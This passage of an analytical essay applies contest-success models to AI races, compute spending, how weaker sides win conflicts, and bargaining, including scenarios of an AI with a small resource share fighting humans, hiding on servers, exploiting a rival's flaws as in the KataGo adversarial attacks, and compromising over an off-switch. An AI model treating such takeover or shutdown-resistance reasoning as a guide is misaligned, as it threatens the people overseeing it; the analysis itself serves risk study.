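Knowing more makes this race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if the others are weak too. If capabilities are public, the leader takes large risks whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. When enmity is lower, making capabilities public can instead reduce the danger. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if both capabilities are public.

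These results depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replaced that assumption with the difference form for a race between two states. Their decisiveness parameter m corresponds to Hirshleifer's k. Solving their model for two equally capable states that know they are equal gives a safety level of 2/(me), capped at 1. With e = 1, both states choose full safety at m = 2, a safety level of one half at m = 4, and one fifth at m = 10. They choose more safety when m is low because a small lead is then less likely to decide the race, so cutting safety is less worth the risk.

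Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that making capabilities public increases the risk only in very decisive races. In one of their examples, public information is safer than private information until m reaches 6. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had only 4.

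*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a similar calculation, assuming that a racing country lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.85. If two countries are tied and only one races, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 percent when the model's measure of technological uncertainty is 0.1, but only to 54 percent when that measure is 1.

In the models so far, each side chooses once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, instead lets states decide whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A laggard waits if it is far behind or not very hostile to the leader. A hostile laggard that is fairly close uses the technology now, so the danger may fall if it catches up. This conflicts with the idea that close races are always the most dangerous. As a remedy, *The IAEA Solution* proposes that the leader share some discoveries if the laggard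 agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental evidence on how laggards behave. Pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that paid more immediately but built up a risk that only the chooser bore. People who fell behind chose the unsafe kind more often than those who were ahead, and people were also more likely to choose it after their opponent had. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, and because the risk was not shared, the experiment leaves out the shared disaster that is central to the other models.

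Changing the price of compute has uncertain effects on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that more expensive compute makes equal competitors safer only if performance grows faster with resources than safety does. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster very unlikely, but subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals can increase the danger.

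### Whether rivals would stop

Rivals might stop short of a disaster that would hurt everyone. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms whose profits rise with their own technology and fall with their rival's. Pushing the technology further also raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm can stop at any time but cannot start again.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race always ends by the point where a firm would stop even if it thought its rival's technology would never advance again. Either firm can stop there, knowing that the other will notice and do the same. But if the firms take too long to notice, racing until disaster can also be an equilibrium. If each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop, racing is the only equilibrium.

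So transparency about whether a rival has stopped can prevent a disaster, although transparency about its capability increased the risk in some of the earlier models. Faster detection also has a drawback, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With three companies racing, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the companies followed a common rule that served their joint interests, it would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 percent.

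Companies race in this model mainly because each wants to win the prize and ignores the danger it creates for the others. Gan attributes about 65 percent of the difference in risk to the prize, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies use half their compute for research, and then set the contest's sensitivity to produce that result. The prize therefore accounts for whatever speed the other motives cannot explain, so his estimates are not independent evidence that competition matters this much.

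Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In his model, it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much as before from going faster.

### Spending on AI compute in 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, mostly to expand their capacity for AI, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX*. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the annual total at nearly three times that of two years earlier. Amazon plans to spend the most, at $220 billion, and Meta the least, at $135 billion to $145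 billion.

If these were four equal rivals in a contest with r = 0.6, they would together spend 45 percent of the prize's value. A year of spending at this rate, if all of it went towards winning, would make sense for a prize worth about $1.6 trillion.

But much of this money does not go towards winning a contest. Chips also run services that customers pay for, and a company still owns its data centres if it loses the race. According to 金融界's *四大科技巨头AI资本开支突破万亿美元 今年计划投入7450亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Financial Times* reporting, the investments have begun to speed up revenue growth, especially in cloud computing. 金融界 also reported in August 2026 that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, thought even $220 billion would not meet the demand for cloud infrastructure, though he has an obvious interest in defending the investment. The same report said that Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent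 company, were now spending more cash than they brought in. This could be a sign of waste, but it is also normal when a company builds something that will earn money later.

In Gan's model, a racing company uses 50 percent of its compute for research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. If the four companies divided their 2026 investment the same way, about $365 billion would go to research. Some of that spending would still be useful without any rivals, because better models also make better products.

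Measuring dissipation requires comparing what companies spend with what they would spend if they were not competing. For research, Gan's equations imply that the common rule would cut spending from 50 percent of each company's compute to about 0.06 percent, so nearly all of the research would be due to racing. The second figure is so low because the model assumes that fast development is very dangerous and leaves out what customers would gain from having better AI sooner.

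## When does the weaker side win?

A weaker side can win more often than its resources suggest if it commits a larger share of them, needs less from the conflict, fights where defence is easier or luck counts for more, or finds a flaw in its opponent. Most of these advantages shrink as the gap in resources grows. At r = 1, greater effort can give a side with 40 percent of the resources an even chance, but a side with 10 percent still loses about two-thirds of the time. Exploiting a specific flaw can matter far more. In the game Go, a program that human amateurs could beat used this approach to win 97 percent of its games against one of the strongest programs in the world.

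### Greater effort

The contests described so far had a prize of fixed value. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) considered a prize made up of whatever the two sides produce with the resources they do not spend on fighting. He argued that the poorer side has reason to fight harder, so its share of the prize is often larger than its share of the resources.

Suppose the two sides have 100 units between them. One commits x units to fighting, the other commits y, and the rest produces an income I = 100 − x − y, which goes to the winner. The first side wins with probability p, given by the ratio form. If it moves one more unit from production to fighting, its chance of winning rises by r·p(1 − p)/x, but the income it might win falls by one unit. The gain and the expected loss are equal when

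x = r(1 − p)·I.

The same reasoning for the other side gives y = r·p·I. Dividing the first equation by the second gives x/y = (1 − p)/p, which equals (y/x)^r in the ratio form. This holds only if x and y are equal, so both sides commit 100r/(2(1 + r)) units, however unequal they were at the start.

At r = 1, a side with 70 units and a side with 30 each commit 25 units to fighting and win equally often. The poorer side commits as much as the richer one because it has little production of its own to lose by fighting, and most of what it can win comes from the richer side's production.

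This works only if the poorer side has enough to match its opponent. If it has 10 units against 90, it commits all 10, the richer side commits about 22, and the poorer side wins 32 percent of the time. When r = 1 and the poorer side has less than a quarter of the resources, its chance of winning is the square root of its share, so a side with 1 percent would win 10 percent of the time, by committing 1 unit against 9. This is close to Christiano's guess about an AI with 1 percent of the world's resources, although he reached it without this model.

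The table gives the poorer side's chance of winning. The last column shows what would happen if both sides committed everything.

| r | Share needed for an even chance | 60–40 | 70–30 | 90–10 | 90–10, everything committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 19% | 50% | 50% | 41% | 21% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 50% | 32% | 10% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 45% | 17% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% | 29% | 7% | 0.02% |

In a more decisive conflict, both sides want to commit more resources to fighting, and the poorer side runs out sooner. At r = 4, a side with 30 percent of the resources wins slightly less than 30 percent of the time, so fighting increases the richer side's share. Hirshleifer also concluded that the richer side gains relative to the poorer side only when conflict is decisive enough.

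The poorer side can win a larger share and still end up worse off. In the 70–30 case at r = 1, the sides waste half their resources on fighting and each expects an income of 25, but the poorer side could have produced 30 in peace. If it starts with only 10 units, it expects about 22 from fighting, more than twice what it could produce in peace. At r = 1, the poorer side gains from fighting only if it has less than a quarter of the total.

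The weaker side can gain further if the richer side is more productive. Suppose the richer side in a 60–40 conflict produces twice as much with each unit. It then gives up twice as much income for each unit it moves to fighting, so at r = 1 it commits about 23 units while the poorer side commits 33, and the poorer side wins 59 percent of the time. An AI company whose chips earn more from customers may be less willing to divert them to a conflict.

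The effect is weaker if the two sides' production is complementary, meaning that each side's work makes the other's more valuable. *The Paradox of Power* (Heley 2022) includes a parameter s for this in its version of the model. At s = 1, the two sides' output adds up. At s = 2 and r = 1, solving the model for a 70–30 split gives the poorer side a 41.5 percent chance of winning instead of 50 percent. The poorer side diverts less to fighting because its small contribution to production is now more valuable.

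Some laboratory evidence supports the paradox. *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (Duffy and Kim, 2003) describes an experiment by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith in which pairs of people divided their resources between producing income and taking it from each other. Under some of the rules for dividing the income, the two people's incomes ended up closer together than their starting resources had been.

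But people do not always choose as the theory predicts. In Duffy and Kim's experiment, groups of ten chose whether to produce or to prey on producers, and the producers chose how much to devote to defence. They often devoted too little, which attracted more predators. A weaker attacker could benefit from such a mistake even when its rival has ample resources.

The paradox holds only when the richer side has a better use for its resources than fighting. If losing would destroy the richer side, it has no reason to protect its income, and the last column of the table becomes the better guide. A company might let a small rival outspend it in a dispute over customers but commit all its compute to preventing a takeover of its data centres.

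### Higher stakes and smaller aims

The weaker side may also fight harder because it has more at stake. In 1975 the political scientist Andrew Mack used this idea to explain why large countries lose small wars. A large country can lose without being destroyed, so its public or elite eventually tires of the war and forces it to withdraw, which the weaker side usually can't do.

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, found that the weaker side won nearly 30 percent of asymmetric wars between 1800 and 1998. He measured a state's power as its population multiplied by the size of its armed forces, and called a war asymmetric if one side had at least ten times as much power as the other. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere, which left a minimum ratio of 5 to 1.

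The share also rose over time. The French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013), a summary of the book that Arreguín-Toft later wrote on the subject, gives these figures:

| Period | Asymmetric wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

The last period includes only 43 wars, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 36 to 66 percent. Even so, the increase since the early nineteenth century is unlikely to be due to chance.

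Some of these wars were less unequal than the definition suggests. A country with 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times as many soldiers counts as ten times as powerful, but it has only 76 percent of the two sides' soldiers. If every war had been like this, a 29 percent success rate for the weaker side would imply an r of about 0.8 for soldiers, close to Hwang's estimates for European battles. Many of the wars were more lopsided, which would make r lower.

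Arreguín-Toft doubts that Mack's theory explains the results. Strong states sometimes care a lot about distant wars. Britain, for example, fought two small republics in South Africa because it thought its route to India, and therefore its empire, depended on the region. Mack's theory also does not explain why some asymmetric wars end quickly and others last for years, or why weaker sides win more often than they used to even though the threshold for inequality has stayed the same.

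He proposes instead that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. The stronger side can attack the enemy's forces directly, or indirectly through what he calls barbarism, which includes violence against civilians. The weaker side can defend directly, or indirectly through guerrilla warfare. He expects the stronger side to win when both sides take the same approach, direct or indirect, and to struggle when their approaches differ. Guerrillas, for instance, can avoid the battles that a conventional army is built to win.

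The records fit this theory. Souva (2007), reviewing *How the Weak Win Wars*, reports that stronger sides won about 77 percent of contests when the two sides' approaches matched but only 37 percent when they differed. The weaker side's odds of winning were therefore almost six times as high when the approaches differed.

That may overstate the effect of strategy, because states do not choose strategies at random. Souva notes that geography, technology, leaders and the type of government probably influence the choice, and some of these could also affect who wins. He thinks the book does not test the role of government properly, because it does not consider the governments on both sides. It also judges whether weaker sides had access to modern weapons only by whether they received outside help, although they could have bought weapons themselves. The book reports only combined results, so readers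 cannot tell how often guerrilla warfare fails.

Disputes short of war offer some support for Mack's emphasis on motivation. In *Resolve, Capabilities, and the Outcomes of Interstate Disputes, 1816–1976* (1983), Zeev Maoz found that relative resolve explained outcomes better than relative capabilities did. Hindsight may distort measures of resolve, as it may have distorted the leadership ratings in Dupuy's database. But the result is consistent with Carroll and Kenkel's finding that the standard capability ratio predicts outcomes very poorly.

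Many weaker sides won these wars without conquering their opponents. North Vietnam only had to keep fighting until the United States left. If a side needs only to survive, a draw counts as a win. The earlier formula for draws multiplies the opponent's score by 1.5. Under that formula, the smaller side in a 60–40 conflict wins outright 31 percent of the time but avoids defeat 50 percent of the time. With a 90–10 split, the figures are 7 and 14 percent.

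The outcome of a conflict among AI systems therefore depends partly on what the stronger side would lose by giving up. A state might stop pursuing an AI that hides on a few servers if the search became too expensive, but it would be much less likely to stop if it believed the AI could later overthrow it.

### Attack and defence

A defender may get more or less out of each unit of compute than an attacker does. This can be represented with the weighted ratio form that Jia and Skaperdas use for defenders. If each of the defender's units counts as four of the attacker's and r = 1, a defender with 40 percent of the resources wins 73 percent of the time, and one with 10 percent wins 31 percent.

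The attacker can respond by committing more resources. In Hirshleifer's model with r = 1 and a 70–30 split, a poorer defender with this fourfold advantage would win 80 percent of the time if both sides still committed 25 units. In equilibrium, the attacker commits 33 units and the defender 17, and the defender wins 67 percent of the time.

In *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025) also let an attacker and a defender each divide their resources between production and conflict. They find that the defender may spend more on the conflict than the attacker, even if it has no special fear of losses. In other cases, the attacker spends everything on the conflict. They suggest that these results may help explain Ukraine's sustained defence and Russia's militarised economy.

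Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that the defender's advantage often changes as both sides grow, which a fixed weight does not account for. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, as both sides invest more, the balance shifts towards the attacker at first and the defender later. A larger invasion can exploit gaps in a thinly guarded border, but with enough troops the defender can cover the whole border.

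An invented example shows how this could work for software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each unit of compute gives a side a 10 percent chance of finding any given flaw. The defender patches every flaw it finds, and the attacker breaks in if it finds a flaw the defender missed. The table gives the attacker's chance of breaking in.

| Combined compute | Attacker has 60% | Attacker has 90% | Attacker has 40% | Attacker has 10% |
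|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 45% | 61% | 33% | 9% |
| 10 units | 97% | almost 100% | 87% | 33% |
| 100 units | 14% | 99% | 2% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 units | almost 0% | 0.03% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

When the two sides have 10 units of compute in total, an attacker with 40 percent of it usually succeeds. When they have 1,000, even an attacker with 90 percent almost always fails, because the defender's 100 units are enough to find nearly every flaw. The weaker side's chance of winning therefore depends on its role and the total compute as well as its share. A weak attacker does best when total compute is intermediate, and a weak defender benefits if both sides' compute keeps growing.

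The example assumes that the defender can patch every flaw it finds and that nobody adds new ones. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 54 planted flaws but patched only 43. Newer systems may do better. But if the defender in the example could patch only four fifths of the flaws it found, the attacker would break in 89 percent of the time once both sides had enough compute to find every flaw. Beyond that point, more compute would help the defender only if it improved the patching.

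### Choosing the less decisive front

A weaker side can also choose to fight where resources matter less. *Contests in two fronts*, by de Miguel-Arribas, Morón-Vidal and colleagues, models a conflict with one front where r is above 1, such as conventional war, and another where r is below 1, such as guerrilla war. Each side divides its resources between the two fronts, and a side that wins both takes everything.

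In one version, if each side wins one front, each also keeps all the resources both sides spent on the front it won. When r is 5 on one front and 0.5 on the other, a side with less than about 79 percent of its rival's resources does best to put everything into the less decisive front, where r is 0.5. The richer side does best to put most of its resources into the other front, which it wins unopposed.

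In a 60–40 conflict, the richer side sends 53 units to the decisive front and about 7 to the other, where the poorer side sends all 40 of its own. The poorer side wins that other front 71 percent of the time. It then has 47 units against 53, and the conflict stops because the model has no equilibrium in which sides this close in resources fight. The other 29 percent of the time, the poorer side loses both fronts and all its resources.

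A side with 10 units against 90 has the same 71 percent chance of winning each round, because its rival again sends only a small force to the less decisive front. But each victory increases its resources by only 17 percent, so it needs ten victories in a row to get close enough for the fighting to stop. It does this about 3 percent of the time. In the cases that de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues examined, the poorer side could survive but never eliminate its rival.

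The weaker side's chances depend heavily on the rule for a split result, where each side wins one front. If both sides instead get back what they spent and fight again, repetition favours the richer side. The whole conflict is then equivalent to a single contest in which r is the sum of the two fronts' r values, here 5.5. A side with 45 percent of the resources would win only 25 percent of the time.

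This second version has an equilibrium with fighting only if the poorer side has at least 78 percent of its rival's resources. In both versions, de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues interpret the absence of an equilibrium as peace. That is questionable, because they consider only fixed divisions of resources. The sides might keep fighting and make their divisions unpredictable, as in the Colonel Blotto game.

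The richer side can also stop its opponent from choosing how they compete. For example, an AI with little compute might prefer persuasion to hacking if persuasion depends more on luck. But that would not help it much if its rival could shut down the computers it runs on.

### Exploiting a specific flaw

In all of these models, more resources make a side stronger against every opponent, but experiments with Go programs show that this can fail badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat KataGo, a freely available program that plays far better than any human. Their program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how it would respond to each move.

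The resulting program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched enough positions to play at a superhuman level. Its developers used about 14 percent as much compute as KataGo's training took. If r is about 0.6, as found for Go programs over time, a player with 14 percent of its opponent's compute should win about 23 percent of games.

The attacking program was weak enough overall that human amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The trick also worked against other strong Go programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, used it without computer help to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

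No single scale of playing strength can describe these results, because KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. The attacking program's 97 percent win rate against KataGo means odds of about 32 to 1. On a single scale, odds multiply, so if KataGo were a 1,000 to 1 favourite against an amateur, the attacking program would be a 32,000 to 1 favourite against that amateur, but it loses.

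An Elo rating can still summarise how a system does against a typical group of opponents, but it doesn't show how the system would do against an opponent that had studied it. The values of r from game experiments have the same limitation, because the players mostly trained against themselves and did not search for flaws in a particular rival.

Go programs proved hard to repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One trained KataGo on positions from the known attack. Another alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them. The last used a different kind of neural network, called a vision transformer, and trained it from scratch. The researchers then trained new attacking programs against each defended version:

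| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and defence | 81% |
| Different kind of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defences worked against the original attack, but all of them failed against attackers trained to beat them. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same trick. So knowing what kind of flaw a system has may not be enough to remove it.

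The attackers had advantages they might not have in a real conflict. They could play millions of practice games against a copy of their opponent, and that copy did not learn from its defeats. A system would be harder to study if its developer kept it private and limited how often outsiders could use it. But an AI that had stolen a copy of its rival could practise in secret, and it might need to win only once.

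### How the advantages change as the gap grows

The table compares the weaker side's chance of success at three splits of resources. Every row except the two-front one uses r = 1. The survival row counts a draw as success, and the two-front row counts reaching the point where fighting stops as success. The last row assumes a 20 percent chance of finding a flaw that gives a 97 percent chance of winning.

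| Weaker side's advantage | 60–40 | 90–10 | 99–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, both commit everything | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| Fights harder for a jointly produced prize | 50% | 32% | 10% |
| Needs only to survive | 50% | 14% | 1.5% |
| Each unit counts as four in defence | 73% | 31% | 4% |
| Puts everything into the less decisive front | 71% | 3% | 0.02% |
| May find a specific flaw | 51% | 27% | 20% |

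Greater effort helps the weaker side most when r is low and the richer side has something to protect besides its position in the conflict. Effort can no longer make up the difference once the weaker side has nothing left to commit. At r = 2, a side with 1 percent of the resources wins 3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent at r = 1.

If the weaker side needs only a draw, or if defence is easier by a fixed factor, its odds improve by a limited multiple, which a large enough gap in resources outweighs. A weak defender has better prospects if it can find and patch nearly all of its flaws, because the attacker then has few left to find with its extra compute. The advantage of choosing a less decisive front disappears fastest as the gap grows, because a very small side has to win there many times in a row.

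The exception is when the weaker side can exploit a specific flaw in the stronger one, because finding a flaw may require a certain amount of compute rather than a certain share. A side with 1 percent of a very large total might have enough compute for the search, while a side with 40 percent of a small total might not. The stronger side can use its extra compute to look for its own flaws first, but in the Go experiments even defenders built to resist the original attack lost most of their games to the next one.

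## Does a share of resources become the same share of a settlement?

A settlement tends to follow each side's chance of winning a fight, because neither side will accept much less than it could expect from fighting. The contest success function therefore affects settlements as well as fights. If r is 1 and both sides have the same amount to lose by fighting, a side with 60 percent of the compute can expect about 60 percent of a settlement. It can expect more if r is higher or if its rival has more to lose. Bargaining can also fail. With three or more parties, the split depends on who can ally with whom.

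### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight, since war destroys some of what they are fighting over. Suppose one side has a 70 percent chance of winning, the winner would take the whole prize, and fighting would cost each side 10 percent of the prize's value. Fighting is worth 60 percent of the prize to the stronger side (70 minus 10) and 20 percent to the weaker side (30 minus 10). Any split that gives the stronger side between 60 and 80 percent is better for both than fighting.

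In general, the stronger side's share must lie between p − c₁ and p + c₂, where p is its chance of winning, c₁ is its own cost of fighting and c₂ is its rival's. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. The table gives the range when fighting costs each side 10 percent of the prize.

| Compute | r | Larger side's chance of winning | Larger side's share of a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 0.6 | 56% | 46–66% |
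| 60–40 | 1 | 60% | 50–70% |
| 60–40 | 2 | 69% | 59–79% |
| 90–10 | 0.6 | 79% | 69–89% |
| 90–10 | 1 | 90% | 80–100% |
| 90–10 | 2 | 98.8% | 89–100% |

A side with 10 percent of the compute could end up with nothing when r is 1 or more. Its chance of winning is no greater than what it would give up to fight, so it can't credibly threaten to fight.

The model does not determine where in the range the two sides settle. If they split equally what they save by not fighting, the larger side gets p + (c₂ − c₁)/2. When their costs are equal, this is the larger side's chance of winning, p. But suppose r = 1, the larger side has 60 percent of the compute, and a fight would cost it 20 percent of the prize and the smaller side only 4 percent. The same equal split then gives the larger side 52 percent of the settlement. Fearon measures costs relative to the value of winning, so a side that cares more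 about the prize has lower costs and can hold out for more.

Dislike of risk widens the range of settlements that both sides would accept. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China agree to share future resources before they know which of them would come to dominate. Without a deal, the winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Forethought assumes that each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally. Each would then value an even chance of 10,000 units or 1 unit the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000.

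On the same assumption, a country with a 92 percent chance of winning would still prefer half the resources to a fight. One with a 90 percent chance would accept as little as 40 percent, and its rival would accept almost nothing, so the chance of winning hardly limits how they could split the resources. But an AI with the same 90 percent chance that valued every unit equally would accept no less than 90 percent, minus what it would lose by fighting.

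### When the two sides disagree about who would win

The bargaining range disappears if both sides are too optimistic about winning. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the disputed resources by fighting, no split satisfies both when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 120 percent.

Two parties could know exactly how much compute each has and still disagree this much about its effect. In a 90–10 conflict, suppose the larger side believes r is 2 and the smaller side believes it is 0.5. They estimate their own chances of winning at 98.8 and 25 percent, which add up to almost 124 percent, so they fight. With the same beliefs in a 60–40 conflict, their estimates add up to only 114 percent, and a deal is still possible.

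Fearon argues that rational parties with the same information should agree about their chances, so any explanation of war has to account for why they do not share what they know. One reason is that each side can gain by bluffing, which makes honest claims hard to believe. Another is that revealing a strength can destroy it. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians would not have believed its claims, and explaining its plan of attack would have helped them prepare. An AI that had found a flaw like the one in KataGo would face the same difficulty, because a rival that saw the flaw could try to fix it.

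In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between AI systems and humans because test scores do not translate into chances of victory, there has been no earlier war between them to learn from, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Two AI systems with similar training might interpret the evidence more similarly.

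### When neither side can trust the other to keep a deal

Even if both sides agree about their chances of winning, one may expect the other to break a settlement. Fearon shows how an advantage from striking first can cause this. Suppose a side wins 75 percent of the time if it attacks first and 50 percent of the time if its rival does, and each side loses 10 percent of the prize's value by fighting. The first side will attack unless it gets at least 65 percent of the prize, and its rival will attack unless it gets at least 40 percent. These shares add up to 105 percent, so no split can keep both from attacking. In general, this happens when the gain from striking first, here 25 percentage points, is greater than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, here 20.

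Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out peace by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 thought striking first was very valuable, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages more often shrink the range of settlements both sides would accept and make other problems harder to solve.

A rapid shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose control of the prize is worth 1 unit this year and 9 units over all later years, and each side would lose 1 unit by going to war now. One side has a 60 percent chance of winning now, but only a 40 percent chance next year. That side can expect 5 units from fighting now (60 percent of 10, minus 1). If it waits, its rival can offer it at most the 1 unit from this year, and next year's settlement will bring it only about 3.6 units (40 percent of 9), for a total of 4.6, so it attacks. If its chance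 were going to fall only to 50 percent, waiting could be worth 5.5 units and a deal would be possible.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts of this kind lie behind preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over things that affect future power. He also uses them to explain why more information does not always bring peace. For example, Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted.

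Compute affects future power, so if a party gives up chips to settle a dispute, its rival will be stronger in the next one and can demand more. Goldstein makes a similar point about conflict between humans and AI. Any compromise over whether an AI may improve itself or must accept an off-switch changes how the two sides would fare in a later conflict. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, even though a split roughly proportional to military strength would be better for both sides.

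Unpredictable changes can also undo a deal. In Sarah Taylor's model in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024), a government offers rebels a share of a country's resources, and then a random shock changes the rebels' strength. Either side can still choose war. Suppose war destroys 20 percent of the prize, the sides start out equal, and shocks are equally large in both directions. Solving the model then shows that an even split guarantees peace only if no shock can raise either side's chance of winning above 62.5 percent. At r = 1, a 67 percent increase in one side's effective compute would reach that limit. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that is less than six months of progress. Taylor also found that once uncertainty is high enough, the government prefers to risk war and offers the rebels less.

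Some prizes seem impossible to divide, such as sole control over a weapons system. Fearon doubts that this often prevents a settlement, because one side can pay the other, or the two can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. If the side with 60 percent of the resources has a 60 percent chance of winning a fight, a lottery with the same odds would spare both sides the damage of fighting. But the lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, which is why Powell treats indivisible prizes as another commitment problem.

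### Could AI systems make more reliable commitments?

An AI system might be able to bind itself in ways that states cannot. A Center on Long-Term Risk research agenda on conflict between powerful AI systems gives the example of an AI that hands a negotiation to a program whose instructions the other side can inspect. These programs could make conditional commitments, such as to cooperate only with a program that has made the same commitment.

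DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this idea to private information in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. An AI might reveal a flaw in its rival's software only to a program committed to using the information solely for a settlement. Each side would still have to check that the program it inspects is the one the other will run.

A better ability to make commitments can also make conflict worse. Suppose two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource, and each can see the other's commitment only after a delay. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that both could lock in their demands before discovering that they total 120 percent. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* adds that credible commitments make threats more efficient as well as agreements more stable.

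As a remedy, the center proposes what it calls a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, they could agree to simulate a war if talks fail and accept the result, without having to agree on what is fair. With a 60–40 split and r = 1, the larger side would still get the prize 60 percent of the time, but neither side would lose 10 percent of its value by fighting.

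However, a party may demand more if it expects failed talks to do it little harm. Its rival will then refuse to take part unless it can verify that the demands have not risen. The Center on Long-Term Risk also worries that early AI systems, or the people in charge of them, could make crude commitments that rule out such arrangements later. In the center's earlier analysis, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni warn that strategic pressure early in AI development could make cooperative arrangements too risky to adopt.

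Forethought suggests that great powers could agree to grow at the same pace, so that none gets far enough ahead for a single betrayal to be decisive. They might also build AI systems that enforce the agreement even against the country that built them, or that check compliance without revealing secrets. A deal is worth most while the outcome is still uncertain, but at that stage nobody will have tested the means of enforcing it. Forethought therefore considers more modest deals that expire or cover only some resources.

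### The strategy-stealing assumption

The strategy-stealing assumption is a different reason to expect a share of resources to become the same share of the outcome. In Christiano's argument, 99 groups of humans each match an AI with the same resources as one group.

Christiano took the argument from a theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In these games, each player chooses an action, the players' shares of the prize always add up to 1, and the rules are the same for every player. A coalition with 99 percent of the players can divide itself into 99 teams, each the same size as the opposing 1 percent. Each team independently chooses its actions the same way the opponents do. The opponents and the 99 teams then each get 1 percent of the prize on average, so the coalition gets 99 percent.

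The theorem guarantees less to a smaller majority. A coalition is sure of half the prize if it has at least half the players, two thirds if it has at least two thirds, three quarters if it has at least three quarters, and so on. A coalition with 90 percent of the players is therefore sure of 90 percent of the prize, but one with 60 percent is sure of only 50 percent, because it can form one team to match the opponents' 40 percent and has too few players left for a second. A reply to Taylor's proof notes that this guarantee cannot be improved, since in some games a coalition with almost two thirds of the players cannot get more than half the prize.

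In other games, a majority can get nearly everything. Suppose each player picks a number from 1 to 100, and everyone who picks the most popular number shares the prize. A majority coalition can secretly choose a number at random and have all its members pick it. Each outsider then has a 1 percent chance of picking the same number.

The ratio form shows when dividing helps. The table gives the larger side's chance of winning when its opponent stays in one piece.

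| r | 99 against 1, united | 99 against 1, in 99 groups | 60 against 40, united | 60 against 40, in groups of 40 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
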